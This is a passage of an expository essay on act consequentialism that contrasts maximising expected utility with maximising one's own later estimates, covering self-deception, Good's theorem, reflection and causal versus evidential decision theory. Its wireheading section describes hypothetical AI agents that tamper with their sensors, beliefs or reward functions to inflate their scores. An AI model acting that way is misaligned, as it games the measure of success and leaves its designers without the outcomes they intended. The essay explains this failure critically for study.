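# Maximising expected utility and maximising one's own expectations: act consequentialism, self-deception and wireheading

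## The difference between judging by expectations and maximising them

Act consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are compared with those of the other acts open to the agent. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, so an agent who accepts this view has to choose by an estimate. The estimate is usually expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent who picks the act with the highest expected utility is judging by her expectations. This is different from trying to have high expectations, which she could achieve by coming to believe something false or by lowering the standard against which she judges. The difference matters to moral philosophers who ask whether a pleasant illusion is worth having. It also matters to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), because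 some natural-looking designs produce an agent that aims at high expectations when the designer wanted good outcomes.

### Consequences and estimates

The best-known act consequentialists are the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, they held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other act available to the agent. They also held that only pleasure is good in itself. Many of their successors disagree, and count satisfied preferences, or knowledge, friendship and freedom. The distinction between good outcomes and high expectations applies to all of these theories, so "utility" can mean the value of an outcome according to whichever theory is used.

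An old complaint against consequentialism is that it would have agents calculate every consequence of every act for every person for all time, which is impossible. Consequentialists have several replies, but on any of them an agent who wants good outcomes needs something to guide her choice, and she does not yet know how much utility the outcome will have. She has only beliefs of varying strength. A credence is the strength of a belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the act will lead to that outcome.

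Alice, in an example from the same encyclopedia entry, meets a runaway teenager who asks for money to get home. She buys a bus ticket, with good reason to think that it will help. The bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies. Suppose that before she paid she gave a credence of 0.999 to a safe arrival, worth 10, and 0.001 to a fatal crash, worth −1,000. The expected utility of buying the ticket was then

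0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99.

If refusing was sure to bring an outcome worth 0, the ticket was the better choice by this measure, but its actual utility was −1,000. Consequentialists disagree about whether Alice therefore acted wrongly. The figure of 8.99 stood in for the actual utility, which Alice could not know when she chose. It was not a forecast, and no possible outcome had that value.

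The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for using an average rather than some other summary because a good rule ignores no possible result of an act, however extreme or improbable, and counts each in proportion to its probability. If Alice looked only at the worst outcome, she would never buy anyone a bus ticket. She would buy the ticket even when one bus in three crashed if she looked only at the most likely outcome.

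In symbols, where *w* ranges over the ways the world might turn out, P is the agent's credence when she chooses and U is utility, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*).

In this formula, "expected" means only that the average uses credences as weights. In ordinary speech, though, a person's expectations are what she looks forward to, so someone told to maximise expected utility may think she should look forward to as much as possible. If a hypnotist had persuaded Alice that buses never crash, her estimate would have gone up from 8.99 to 10, but the bus would have been just as dangerous.

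### Two rules for the same choice

In a short LessWrong post, *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) illustrates the mistake with an example. A designer wants an artificial agent to make the world good according to some utility function, and gives it a routine, CalculateUtility, which works out the utility of the world from whatever the agent knows at the time. The designer could program the agent to choose the action after which it predicts the routine will return the highest number. Alternatively, the agent could predict what each action would do to the world and run the routine now, on those predictions.

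JGWeissman uses a choice between two options to show how these similar-looking programs differ. The post uses letters for the utilities, but numbers are easier to follow. Option A creates a world worth 2 and makes the agent falsely believe that the world is worth 10. Option B creates a world worth 6, which the agent will perceive correctly. The agent knows all this when it chooses.

| | Utility of the resulting world | Agent's later estimate |
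|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 10 |
| Option B | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises expected utility compares 2 with 6 and takes option B. An agent that maximises its own expectations compares 10 with 6 and takes option A. The second agent is content with the result, but its world is worth 2 when it could have been worth 6.

The estimate that an agent makes later, with the beliefs and the evaluating function it then has, is its perceived utility. The average of that later estimate, by the agent's present credences, is expected perceived utility. If *e* is the later estimate,

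EPU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*, *e* | *a*) × *e*,

where the sum runs over every combination of a world and an estimate. This is what "maximising one's own expectations" amounts to as a rule of choice.

Both formulas use the same P. The agent that takes option A correctly predicts that the world will be worth 2, but this prediction has no effect on its choice, because its program multiplies the credences by *e* and not by U(*w*). Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two agents that differ in the same way. Their "utility agent" and "RL agent" (for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can) have the same beliefs about what each action will do to the world. The utility agent uses those beliefs to weight the value of the resulting state, while the RL agent uses them to weight the reward it will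 observe. If set to play chess, the utility agent would try to reach a winning position on the board, and a sufficiently intelligent RL agent would try to make its sensors report a win.

The same point holds when the agent is unsure whether option A will fool it. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.7 to forming the false belief and 0.3 to seeing the world accurately. The expected perceived utility of option A is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is still more than the 6 from option B. The agent would prefer B only if its credence in being fooled were below one half. The expected utility of option A is 2 at any credence, since the world has a utility of 2 whether or not the agent is fooled.

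A commenter on *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* objected that no rational agent could ever detect an option like A, because it would have to infer both that the act leads to a world worth 2 and that it leads to a world worth 10. The reply was that the agent has to infer that the act leads to a world worth 2, and that it will later believe the act has led to a world worth 10. These inferences don't conflict, because one is about the world and the other is about the agent's future beliefs. The commenter then asked how an agent could work out that it is going to believe something without believing it already. People do this routinely. A man on his way to a party may foresee, while still reasoning soundly, that by midnight he will wrongly think he is fit to drive, and hand over his car keys for that reason.

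The objector was right on a narrower point. In many AI programs, an entry in the knowledge base is both the program's record of a fact and its belief in that fact, so the program cannot distinguish achieving its goal from merely acquiring the entry "goal achieved". Such a program cannot represent what is wrong with option A, but this limitation does not show that the distinction is unreal.

The wrong program is also easy to write. JGWeissman remarks that a designer who had built the agent to have accurate beliefs might well have expected it to work. In most choices it would work, because as long as the agent's later estimate is accurate, the act expected to lead to the highest estimate is also the one expected to lead to the best outcome. The programs can choose differently when an act can make the later estimate inaccurate.

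### Wireheading

JGWeissman calls the failure of the agent that takes option A "wireheading". The word comes from science fiction, where a wirehead is a person with a wire to the pleasure centre of the brain. Olds and Milner discovered the phenomenon behind it at McGill University in Montreal. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), they found that a weak current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward.

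Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints the account that Olds wrote for *Scientific American* two years after the paper. An electrode meant for the sleep-control area of the mid-brain had ended up in a different nerve pathway. Whenever the rat went to one corner of its box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. Olds at first took this for curiosity. He then kept the animal without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food. Later animals could press a lever to stimulate themselves. After a few minutes of learning, the first of these pressed it about once every five seconds for half an hour. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went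 to sleep.

Critics suggested that the lever-pressing was only a kind of seizure. Olds replied by showing that rats learn a maze for the current in essentially the same way as hungry rats learn it for food, which is good evidence that the current worked as a reward. Retellings tend to add to the story. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Olds did report that rats neglected food, but he also reported that the first rat wandered off after several visits to its corner and fell asleep.

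The reward signal in a rat's brain ordinarily accompanies things like food, so it steers the animal towards what it needs. The electrode supplied the signal without the food, which is how the experiment resembles option A. But the rats learned by trial which movements brought the current, whereas JGWeissman's agent foresees its own error and chooses it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly cautions that a mammal's brain does not fit the formal model of an agent with a utility function, though its reward and aversion signals play an analogous part.

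An agent's estimate of the world's utility depends on the evidence it receives, the beliefs it holds, and the function it uses to evaluate what it believes. The agent can raise the estimate by interfering with any of the three, and could again end up with an estimate of 10 for a world worth 2.

If the agent corrupts its evidence, it makes its observations match those of a world worth 10, and reasons from them as it always did. Everitt and Hutter's chess player does this when it alters its sensors. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stops driving when it finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent set all its own observations.

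An agent can raise its expectations by changing its beliefs, even when its evidence is sound. It might erase an unwelcome fact from its memory and so conclude that things are better than they are. The human counterpart is self-deception, bringing oneself to hold a belief because it is welcome, against one's evidence. Everitt and colleagues call the artificial version belief tampering. They point out that to give an agent a reason to do it, the designer would have to make the agent predict its own future "mental states" and assign rewards to those instead of to future states of the world. An agent designed this way would maximise expected perceived utility.

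An agent that changes its evaluating function need not have any false beliefs about the world, even though the altered function returns 10. JGWeissman notes in a footnote that an agent could rewrite CalculateUtility to give large values to states that would have come about anyway. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives updates to its reward function from the manufacturer and learns to write its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. The agent's present utility function is the one it has when it chooses, and by that function the world is still worth 2.

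In the broad sense, wireheading covers all three. It means raising the signal or estimate that measures success instead of achieving what that signal or estimate was meant to measure. Usage varies. Everitt and Hutter keep the word for an agent that subverts its evidence or its reward, and treat self-modification as a related problem for a separate paper. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* applies it to the corruption of the utility function. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it more narrowly than either, only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. A commenter there would prefer one word for all these problems, arguing that one design change would prevent them all. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits the term to manipulating the measuring process, and excludes exploiting a measure that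 works as designed but captures the goal badly. The broad sense best suits the contrast between the two rules, because an agent that maximises expected perceived utility has no reason to care which of the three it interferes with.

This leaves open what makes an act right. Act consequentialists disagree about whether rightness depends on the act's actual outcome or on its expected utility at the time of choice. They also disagree about whether pleasant expectations and experiences have value of their own. If they do, option A may be worth more than 2. Another disagreement is whether an agent that cares only about outcomes should sometimes choose to believe something false. The disputed questions about artificial agents are whether a capable agent that maximises reward will delude itself, whether judging by its present utility function removes its reason to do so, and whether the AI systems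 that people actually train pursue their own scores at all.

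## When a higher expectation means a better outcome

An agent can expect to think well of the future either because the future will be good or because she will have become too optimistic about it. A little notation separates the two. Write E₀ for her present expectation and E₁ for her later one. The expected utility of an act *a* is then E₀[U | *a*], its expected perceived utility is E₀[E₁[U] | *a*], and the difference between them is the gap for that act:

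gap(*a*) = E₀[E₁[U] | *a*] − E₀[U | *a*].

For simplicity, suppose that she keeps her present utility function, so that any gap between the value she puts on the world and what it is worth must come from her beliefs. In JGWeissman's example, option A leads the agent to put a value of 10 on a world worth 2, so the gap is 8. For option B, the gap is 0.

A gap does not always lead to a bad choice. Expected perceived utility is expected utility plus the gap, so an agent with a gap of 5 for every act would be too optimistic but would still rank the acts correctly. Maximising one's own expectations leads to a worse act only if that act's advantage in the gap exceeds its disadvantage in expected utility, as with Option A, which is 4 behind on expected utility and 8 ahead on the gap.

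### Honest inquiry

Suppose the agent expects to learn something true and to respond by conditioning, which means changing her credences to what they already were on the supposition of the new evidence. Let *k* range over the things she might learn, exactly one of which she will learn. If she learns *k*, her estimate for act *a* will be the average of U(*w*) weighted by P(*w* | *a*, *k*). Her present expectation of that estimate is

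E₀[E₁[U] | *a*] = Σ P(*k* | *a*) × P(*w* | *a*, *k*) × U(*w*)

= Σ P(*w*, *k* | *a*) × U(*w*)

= Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*)

= E₀[U | *a*].

The sums in the first two lines run over every combination of a world and a piece of evidence. The probability of *k* times the probability of *w* given *k* is the probability of both, which gives the second line. Adding up the probability of both over every possible *k* gives the probability of *w*, so the third line no longer contains *k*. This is the law of total expectation, and it makes the gap zero.

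The derivation depends on both assumptions. If she did not condition on *k*, P(*w* | *a*, *k*) would be the wrong weight to use in her later estimate. If she might think she had learned *k* when *k* was false, the probability of *k* would no longer be the probability that she ends up with that estimate.

A medical test shows how the averaging works. A woman has a credence of 0.2 that she has a certain disease. Without treatment, her future is worth 100 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, so her present estimate is 80. The test comes back positive for 80 per cent of people who have the disease and for 5 per cent of people who do not. Her credence that it will come back positive is therefore

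0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

A positive result would raise her credence in the disease to 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 and lower her estimate to 20. A negative result would lower her credence to 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 and raise her estimate to 95. The average of these later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 95 = 80, the same as her current estimate. She can be fairly confident that the test will raise her estimate, since the chance of that is 0.8, but it would rise by only 15 points, whereas a positive result would lower it by 60.

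She might look for a test that is more likely to give her good news. Suppose one comes back negative for every healthy person and for three-quarters of the sick, so that her chance of a negative result is 0.95. If she knows how lenient the test is, a negative result will raise her estimate only to about 84, and a positive one will reduce it to 0. The average is again 80. Nobody who expects to respond honestly to true evidence can expect an investigation to raise her estimate of a fixed prospect, however she chooses what to investigate. If she could forget that the test was lenient, she could expect it to raise her estimate.

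### Why free evidence is still worth having

The woman does have a reason to take the test if she can act on the result. In 1957, A. J. Ayer asked the more general question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him with a proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

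Good's theorem concerns an agent who can either choose an act now or make a free observation first. The expected utility of observing first is never lower than that of choosing now, and it is higher if some possible result would change which act she chooses. Suppose the woman can have a treatment that makes her future worth 70 if she has the disease and 90 if she does not. Treatment without a test has an expected utility of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 90 = 86, compared with 80 for doing nothing. After a positive result, treatment would have an expected utility of 74 and doing nothing 20, while after a negative result the figures would be 89 and 95.

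| Plan | Expected utility now | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a negative result | Average of later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 80 | 20 | 95 | 80 |
| Treatment | 86 | 74 | 89 | 86 |
| Treatment only if the test is positive | 90.8 | 74 | 95 | 90.8 |

The test is worth 4.8 to her, the difference between 90.8 and 86. Yet the gap is zero in every row, so Good's theorem and the law of total expectation are compatible. The test lets her carry out a plan that she otherwise could not, without raising the average estimate of any plan. She is right to expect more from the new plan because its outcomes are better.

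The proof depends on the order of two operations, adding and taking the maximum. Multiplying the value of each act after each result by the probability of that result gives 14.8 for treatment and 4 for no treatment if the result is positive, and 71.2 and 76 if it is negative. A woman who chooses after the test can take the larger figure for each result, which gives a total of 14.8 + 76 = 90.8. If she chooses before the test, she has to add up the figures for each act and take the larger total, which is 86. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because a woman who knows the result can always do what she would have done without it, and she does something else only when she expects to gain.

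Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, remarks that the theorem's conclusion is clearly false without restrictions. The observation must be free, and it must not interfere with what is being observed. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is sure it is dry because he tested it earlier by lighting it, which used it up. In a similar example from Pruss (2026), the experiment is starting a car, which uses gasoline and so can spoil one of the bets the experiment was meant to inform.

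The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise credences. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not hold for agents with imprecise credences, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

The most important assumption for the difference between good outcomes and high expectations is that the agent knows she will respond properly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain. The worm will make him condition on the denial of whatever result he observes. If the woman with the medical test expected this to happen to her, she would expect to have the treatment after a negative result and go without it after a positive one. The expected utility of taking the test would then be 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 20 = 75.2. She would do better to refuse the test, even though it is free, and have the treatment,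 which has an expected utility of 86.

### Foreseen corruption of belief

Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984) that a rational agent should treat her future self as an expert. If P₁ is her later credence function and *r* is any number from 0 to 1, his principle of reflection is

P(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*.

She should believe A to degree *r* now, on the supposition that she will later believe it to that degree. Her present credence in A therefore equals the average of the credences she might later have in it, so the gap is zero for a prospect worth 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false.

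The principle suits an agent who regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. Skyrms uses a condition of the same form to prove Good's theorem without assuming anything else about how the change occurs. The agent need not become certain of any new fact. She might see the test strip only in poor light and become somewhat more confident that it has a line. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) had already extended Good's result to uncertain evidence of this sort.

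But people can foresee changes in their beliefs that they do not regard as learning. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes anyone who takes it 0.99 confident that she can fly by flapping her arms. A woman who is certain that she is about to take LSQ knows that she will have this confidence, so the reflection principle implies that she should have it already. She plainly should not, since taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

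Suppose that being able to fly would be worth 100 to her, that not being able to is worth 0, and that her present credence that she can fly is 0.001. The expected utility of taking LSQ is then 0.1, ignoring the risk that she acts on her new belief and jumps from a rooftop. Her later estimate will be 99, which is 98.9 higher than the expected utility. If she maximised expected utility, she would have no reason to take the drug, but if she maximised her own expectations, she would choose it over any option worth less than 99 that wouldn't distort her beliefs.

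Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, works out what is left of the principle. An agent should obey reflection if she is certain that she will condition and certain that her evidence will be true. Briggs proves this "Qualified Reflection" from the probability axioms and some idealising assumptions, among them that the agent knows her own present credences. The two provisos are the assumptions that made the gap zero in the medical test. Few people can be certain of either, so Briggs also gives a rule for everyone else:

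P(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − D*ᵣ*.

D*ᵣ* is the agent's expected departure from conditioning on true evidence, supposing that she ends up with credence *r*. It is positive if she expects *r* to be too high for the evidence she will then have, and negative if she expects it to be too low. With LSQ it is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989. Subtracting this from 0.99 gives her present credence of 0.001, so she should ignore the news of what she is going to believe.

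For a prospect worth 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, the gap is the average of Briggs's quantity D*ᵣ* over the credences the agent might end up with, weighted by their present probabilities. The gap can be negative, as in an example from William Talbott (1991). You are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it. You will remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will fall from about 1 to 0.1. If the spaghetti is a good thing, the gap is negative because you will later underrate your evening.

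Reflection can also fail when your expected later credence equals your current credence. Patrick Maher (1992) described a magician called Persi, who is going to report how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent certain that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will come away certain that he does. In Briggs's version of the numbers, a report of heads should raise your credence in heads to 0.95, but it will raise it to 1. If he is just as persuasive about tails, a report of tails will lower your credence in heads to 0 when it should be 0.05. You can foresee both errors, but the two reports are equally likely, so the errors cancel and your expected later credence in heads is 0.5, the same as now.

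They stop cancelling when you act on them. Suppose that after Persi's report someone will offer you a ticket for 97 cents that pays a dollar if the report was right. You will buy it, expecting a profit of 3 cents, but at present you expect the purchase to lose you 2 cents. The gap is 5 cents because you will bet on whichever side you are overconfident about. If you have no other use for the report, you should avoid hearing it, even though it is free and usually correct.

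Van Fraassen argued for unqualified reflection on the grounds that anyone who violates it will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 50% chance of taking LSQ. A bookmaker buys from her, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly, with the sale cancelled if she does not take the drug. If she does take it, she will gladly buy the ticket back for 99 cents. By also betting her at even odds that she won't take the drug, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of about 49 cents either way.

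Christensen replied that bets made at different times show only that a person's beliefs at those times disagree, which is no more irrational than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this allows too much disagreement, because planning requires a person's earlier and later selves to agree more than strangers need to. In Briggs's view, the bookmaker profits from the woman's self-doubt. Her present beliefs are consistent, and they include the well-founded belief that she may not reason properly later. This seems right, and it explains why the remedy for the Dutch book is to avoid the drug, not to start believing now that she can fly.

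Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the sirens. Other examples are harder to classify. Luc Bovens (1995) described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens concluded that she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, provided the scientist expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. The law of total expectation supports Briggs, because if the scientist expects honest inquiry to lower her credence on average, her present credence is already too high.

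Briggs adds an example in which the agent chooses her future beliefs more deliberately. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and she is 90 per cent confident that studying there would make her a theist. If she thinks it would do this by spoiling her standards of evidence, enrolment is like LSQ. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence that she now misses, she should defer to the beliefs she would form there. She might also expect it to do some of each. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on whether she now expects the process to track the truth, not on whether she welcomes the belief or has arranged to acquire it.

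### Good news without good effects

Another way to pursue good news involves no corruption of belief. It arises because a conditional probability such as P(*w* | *a*) reflects any correlation between the act and the outcome, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Pruss gives the example of a coin that has already landed, where you can choose a ticket that pays a dollar on heads or one that pays a dollar on tails. If you have not looked at the coin, the expected value of the heads ticket, conditional on your choosing it, is 50 cents. Looking raises this to a dollar without changing the coin or the ticket, because you would then choose the heads ticket only if you had seen heads.

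Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the act with the highest conditional expectation, which is E₀[U | *a*] read literally. The best-known version is in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Causal decision theorists hold that only the difference an act makes should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes them as taking the dependence of outcomes on options to be causal and not merely evidential. The two theories agree about most choices, since acts are evidence for outcomes mainly because they cause them. They disagree when an act is a symptom of something the agent cannot change.

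The standard illustration is the smoking lesion, which Armendt's *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists as "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's. In the example, contrary to fact, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion that some people have from birth tends to cause both cancer and smoking, so the two are correlated. An agent who does not know whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Cancer has a utility of −100 for her, and the mild enjoyment of smoking has a utility of +1. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.2 conditional on smoking and 0.02 conditional on abstaining.

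The evidential values are

smoking: 0.2 × (−100) + 1 = −19

abstaining: 0.02 × (−100) = −2.

By this calculation she should abstain. But she either has the lesion or does not, and nothing she does now will alter that. Let *p* be her credence, before she decides, that she will get cancer. Since smoking has no effect on cancer, a causal theorist uses the same *p* for both acts:

smoking: *p* × (−100) + 1

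abstaining: *p* × (−100).

Smoking is better by 1 whatever *p* is. If she thinks she is as likely to smoke as not, *p* is 0.11, halfway between 0.02 and 0.2, and the values are −10 for smoking and −11 for not smoking. Skyrms's version of the causal theory gives the same result. The agent divides the possibilities according to the causal factors already in place, here the presence or absence of the lesion. She works out the value of each act within each possibility, then averages these values, weighting them by her credences in the possibilities before she acts.

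An act consequentialist has good reason to side with the causal theorists here, because she judges an act by its consequences, and in this example cancer is not a consequence of smoking. She should therefore use causal expected utility wherever it differs from evidential expected utility.

David Lewis complained that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent who abstains gives herself good news about her lesion but has no effect on it. As Gallow puts it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, causal theorists tell you to improve the world, while evidential theorists tell you to give yourself good news about it.

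The woman who abstains deceives no one, including herself, although her case sounds like that of JGWeissman's wireheading agent. After abstaining she will believe that her chance of cancer is 0.02, which is the right credence given her evidence, since 2 in 100 people who abstain get cancer. Supposing she abstains, she now expects −2, and she expects her later estimate to be −2 as well. Supposing she smokes, both figures are −19, so the gap between them is zero for either act.

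She would also refuse to deceive herself. She would judge option A by how good the world is likely to be given that she takes it, which is 2. Taking LSQ is no evidence that she can fly, so she would not see it as good news. An evidential theorist who will respond properly to true evidence makes the same choices as an agent who maximises her own expectations, because the law of total expectation makes the quantities they maximise equal. Their choices diverge once an act can corrupt belief.

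Because of this coincidence, someone who accepts the causal theory but aims at high expectations would abstain, even though she knows that smoking is better by 1. Abstaining would cause her later estimate to be −2 instead of −19. If *p* is 0.11, her later estimate after abstaining is 9 higher than the causal expected utility of abstaining, and all of that difference is due to accurate news about a lesion that she did not affect. So an agent can raise her expectations without improving anything, even if she never believes anything false.

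Evidential theorists can reply with what is known as the tickle defence. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. If so, the agent can find out by introspection whether she has the craving, and once she knows, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The craving "screens off" the correlation between smoking and cancer. Suppose that only people with the craving smoke. Then the cancer rate of 0.2 among smokers is also the rate among people who have the craving but resist it. A woman who knows she has the craving therefore has a 0.2 probability of cancer whether or not she smokes. The evidential value of smoking is still −19, but that of abstaining is now −20, so she should smoke, as the causal theorist said.

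The reply works for this version of the story, but only because the lesion affects her choice solely through something she can notice before she chooses. If the lesion also influenced how she weighs her reasons, in ways she could not detect by introspection, her decision would still be evidence of whether she has it, and abstaining could again be the right choice under the evidential theory.

Newcomb's problem is a harder case for the defence. You can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A psychologist has tested you and predicted your choice. She has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Her prediction need not rest on a feeling that you could detect. If your credence that she predicted correctly is 0.6 whichever you choose, the evidential value of taking one box is $600,000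 and that of taking both is $401,000. Yet whatever she predicted, you would get $1,000 more by taking both.

Skyrms uses a variation on this problem to show that Good's theorem fails for the evidential theory. The psychologist offers you a free look under the opaque box before you choose, and says her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. After looking, you will take both boxes whatever you see, because your choice will no longer be evidence about what the opaque box contains. But before you look, the prospect of taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Looking therefore has an evidential value of $401,000, against $600,000 for taking the opaque box unseen. An evidential theorist would refuse the look, and would pay a good deal to avoid it, even though she would expect to form only true beliefs from what she saw.

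## The view that actual outcomes are the standard and expected utility only a guide

The woman with the medical test wants to know whether she would do better with the treatment or without it, and the answer is already settled by whether she has the disease. If she has it, treatment would give her a future worth 70 instead of 0. If she is healthy, it would give her 90 instead of 100. According to actual-outcome consequentialism, such facts alone determine which act is right, and expected utility is only a means of looking for right acts. An act is right if and only if no available alternative would in fact have better consequences, whatever the agent believed and however good her evidence was.

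G. E. Moore defended this view in 1912. He thought it self-evident that it is always wrong to knowingly make the world worse than it would have been if one had acted differently. Some of his opponents agreed that anyone who knew for certain which act would have the best total consequences would have a duty to choose it. But because people hardly ever know this, these opponents concluded that rightness must depend on what the agent had reason to expect. Moore thought this conclusion unnecessary, because an agent's ignorance affects whether she deserves blame but not whether her act is right.

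The way people ask for advice supports him. Suppose Alice asks a mechanic whether she should buy the runaway's bus ticket, and the mechanic knows that the bus's brakes are about to fail. "Yes, given your evidence" would be a useless answer, because Alice wants to know whether the ticket will get the runaway home. The mechanic should tell her not to buy it. A defender of expected utility can reply that the mechanic's warning changes her evidence, and so changes what she ought to do. This explains why she should listen to the mechanic, but it explains less well why she could think, before he spoke, that he might know better than she did what she ought to do.

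In a 1973 passage quoted in Feldman's *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), J. J. C. Smart suggested that utilitarians call an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to do so on the agent's evidence. Smart immediately corrected the second definition, because the goodness of the results has to be weighted by their probability. By these definitions, Alice's purchase was rational but wrong.

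The correction matters in the medical example, where the woman has a credence of 0.8 before the test that she is healthy. If she is healthy, the right act is to go without treatment, but treatment has the higher expected utility. If she wanted to maximise her chance of acting rightly, she would refuse it. But an actual-outcome consequentialist cares about right acts because she cares about outcomes, and needless treatment lowers the woman's utility by only 10, while going without treatment she needs lowers it by 70. So she should have the treatment, although it is probably the wrong act.

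### Standards and decision procedures

Consequentialists who separate the standard of rightness from the guide to action can answer the complaint that their theory demands endless calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites R. Eugene Bales (1971) for the point that most utilitarians do not offer their principle as a decision procedure, a method to apply consciously before acting. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his calculus before every moral judgement. Sidgwick wrote that we need not always consciously aim at the end that supplies the standard. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer need not calculate forces to play a good shot.

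Agents may even do worse by this standard if they use it as a decision procedure. Calculating takes time, and people make mistakes in their own favour, so an agent who stops to calculate may bring about less good than one who follows a simple rule. Similarly, an investor may judge investments by their total return but do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. Some critics object that a standard has no force if agents ignore it when they decide. But total return is still the investor's reason for choosing the index fund over other methods of investing, and for changing her method if the returns are poor.

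Peter Railton's term "objective consequentialism" (1984) is now common for views of this kind, but the encyclopedia also applies it to theories based on objectively probable rather than actual consequences. The two kinds of theory can give different verdicts on the same act. Suppose a boy who does not know that rotten meat makes people ill feeds some to his sister. Her illness is objectively likely, though he could not have foreseen it. If by luck the meat does her no harm and nothing else would have been better for her, his act was right judged by its actual consequences but wrong judged by the objectively probable ones.

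On the actual-outcome view, expected utility is only a proxy. Alice's estimate of 8.99 was sound, but it did not make buying the ticket any more right. Raising an estimate achieves nothing by itself. In JGWeissman's example, option A is wrong because option B leads to a better world, and the agent's mistaken high estimate of A does not change that. An expectation matters only through the outcome. It can affect the outcome, as when a false belief does some good, and it may be part of the outcome if pleasant states of mind have value, a question Smart raised with a story about electrodes.

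The same is true when the estimate rises for good reasons. A negative test result gives the woman good reason to be more hopeful, but it does not make her any healthier. The test helps only by changing what she does, and it can change it for the worse. Compare having the treatment only after a positive result with having it untested:

- if she is healthy and tests negative (credence 0.76), she gains 10 by avoiding needless treatment;
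- if she is ill and tests negative (credence 0.04), she loses 70 by missing treatment that she needs;
- if she tests positive (credence 0.2), she has the treatment on either plan.

The value of the test is its average gain, 0.76 × 10 − 0.04 × 70 = 4.8. But one time in 25 she would have done better to have the treatment without the test, and on the actual-outcome view she would then have been wrong to rely on it.

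### Whether anyone can calculate expected utility

Consequentialists often recommend expected utility as a guide on the grounds that nobody can work out actual utilities. Feldman argues that expected utilities are even harder to work out. To find the act with the highest actual utility, an agent has to know what her alternatives are, what would follow from each until the end of time, and how good that would be. To calculate expected utilities, she has to find a value and a probability for every outcome that her evidence leaves open under each alternative.

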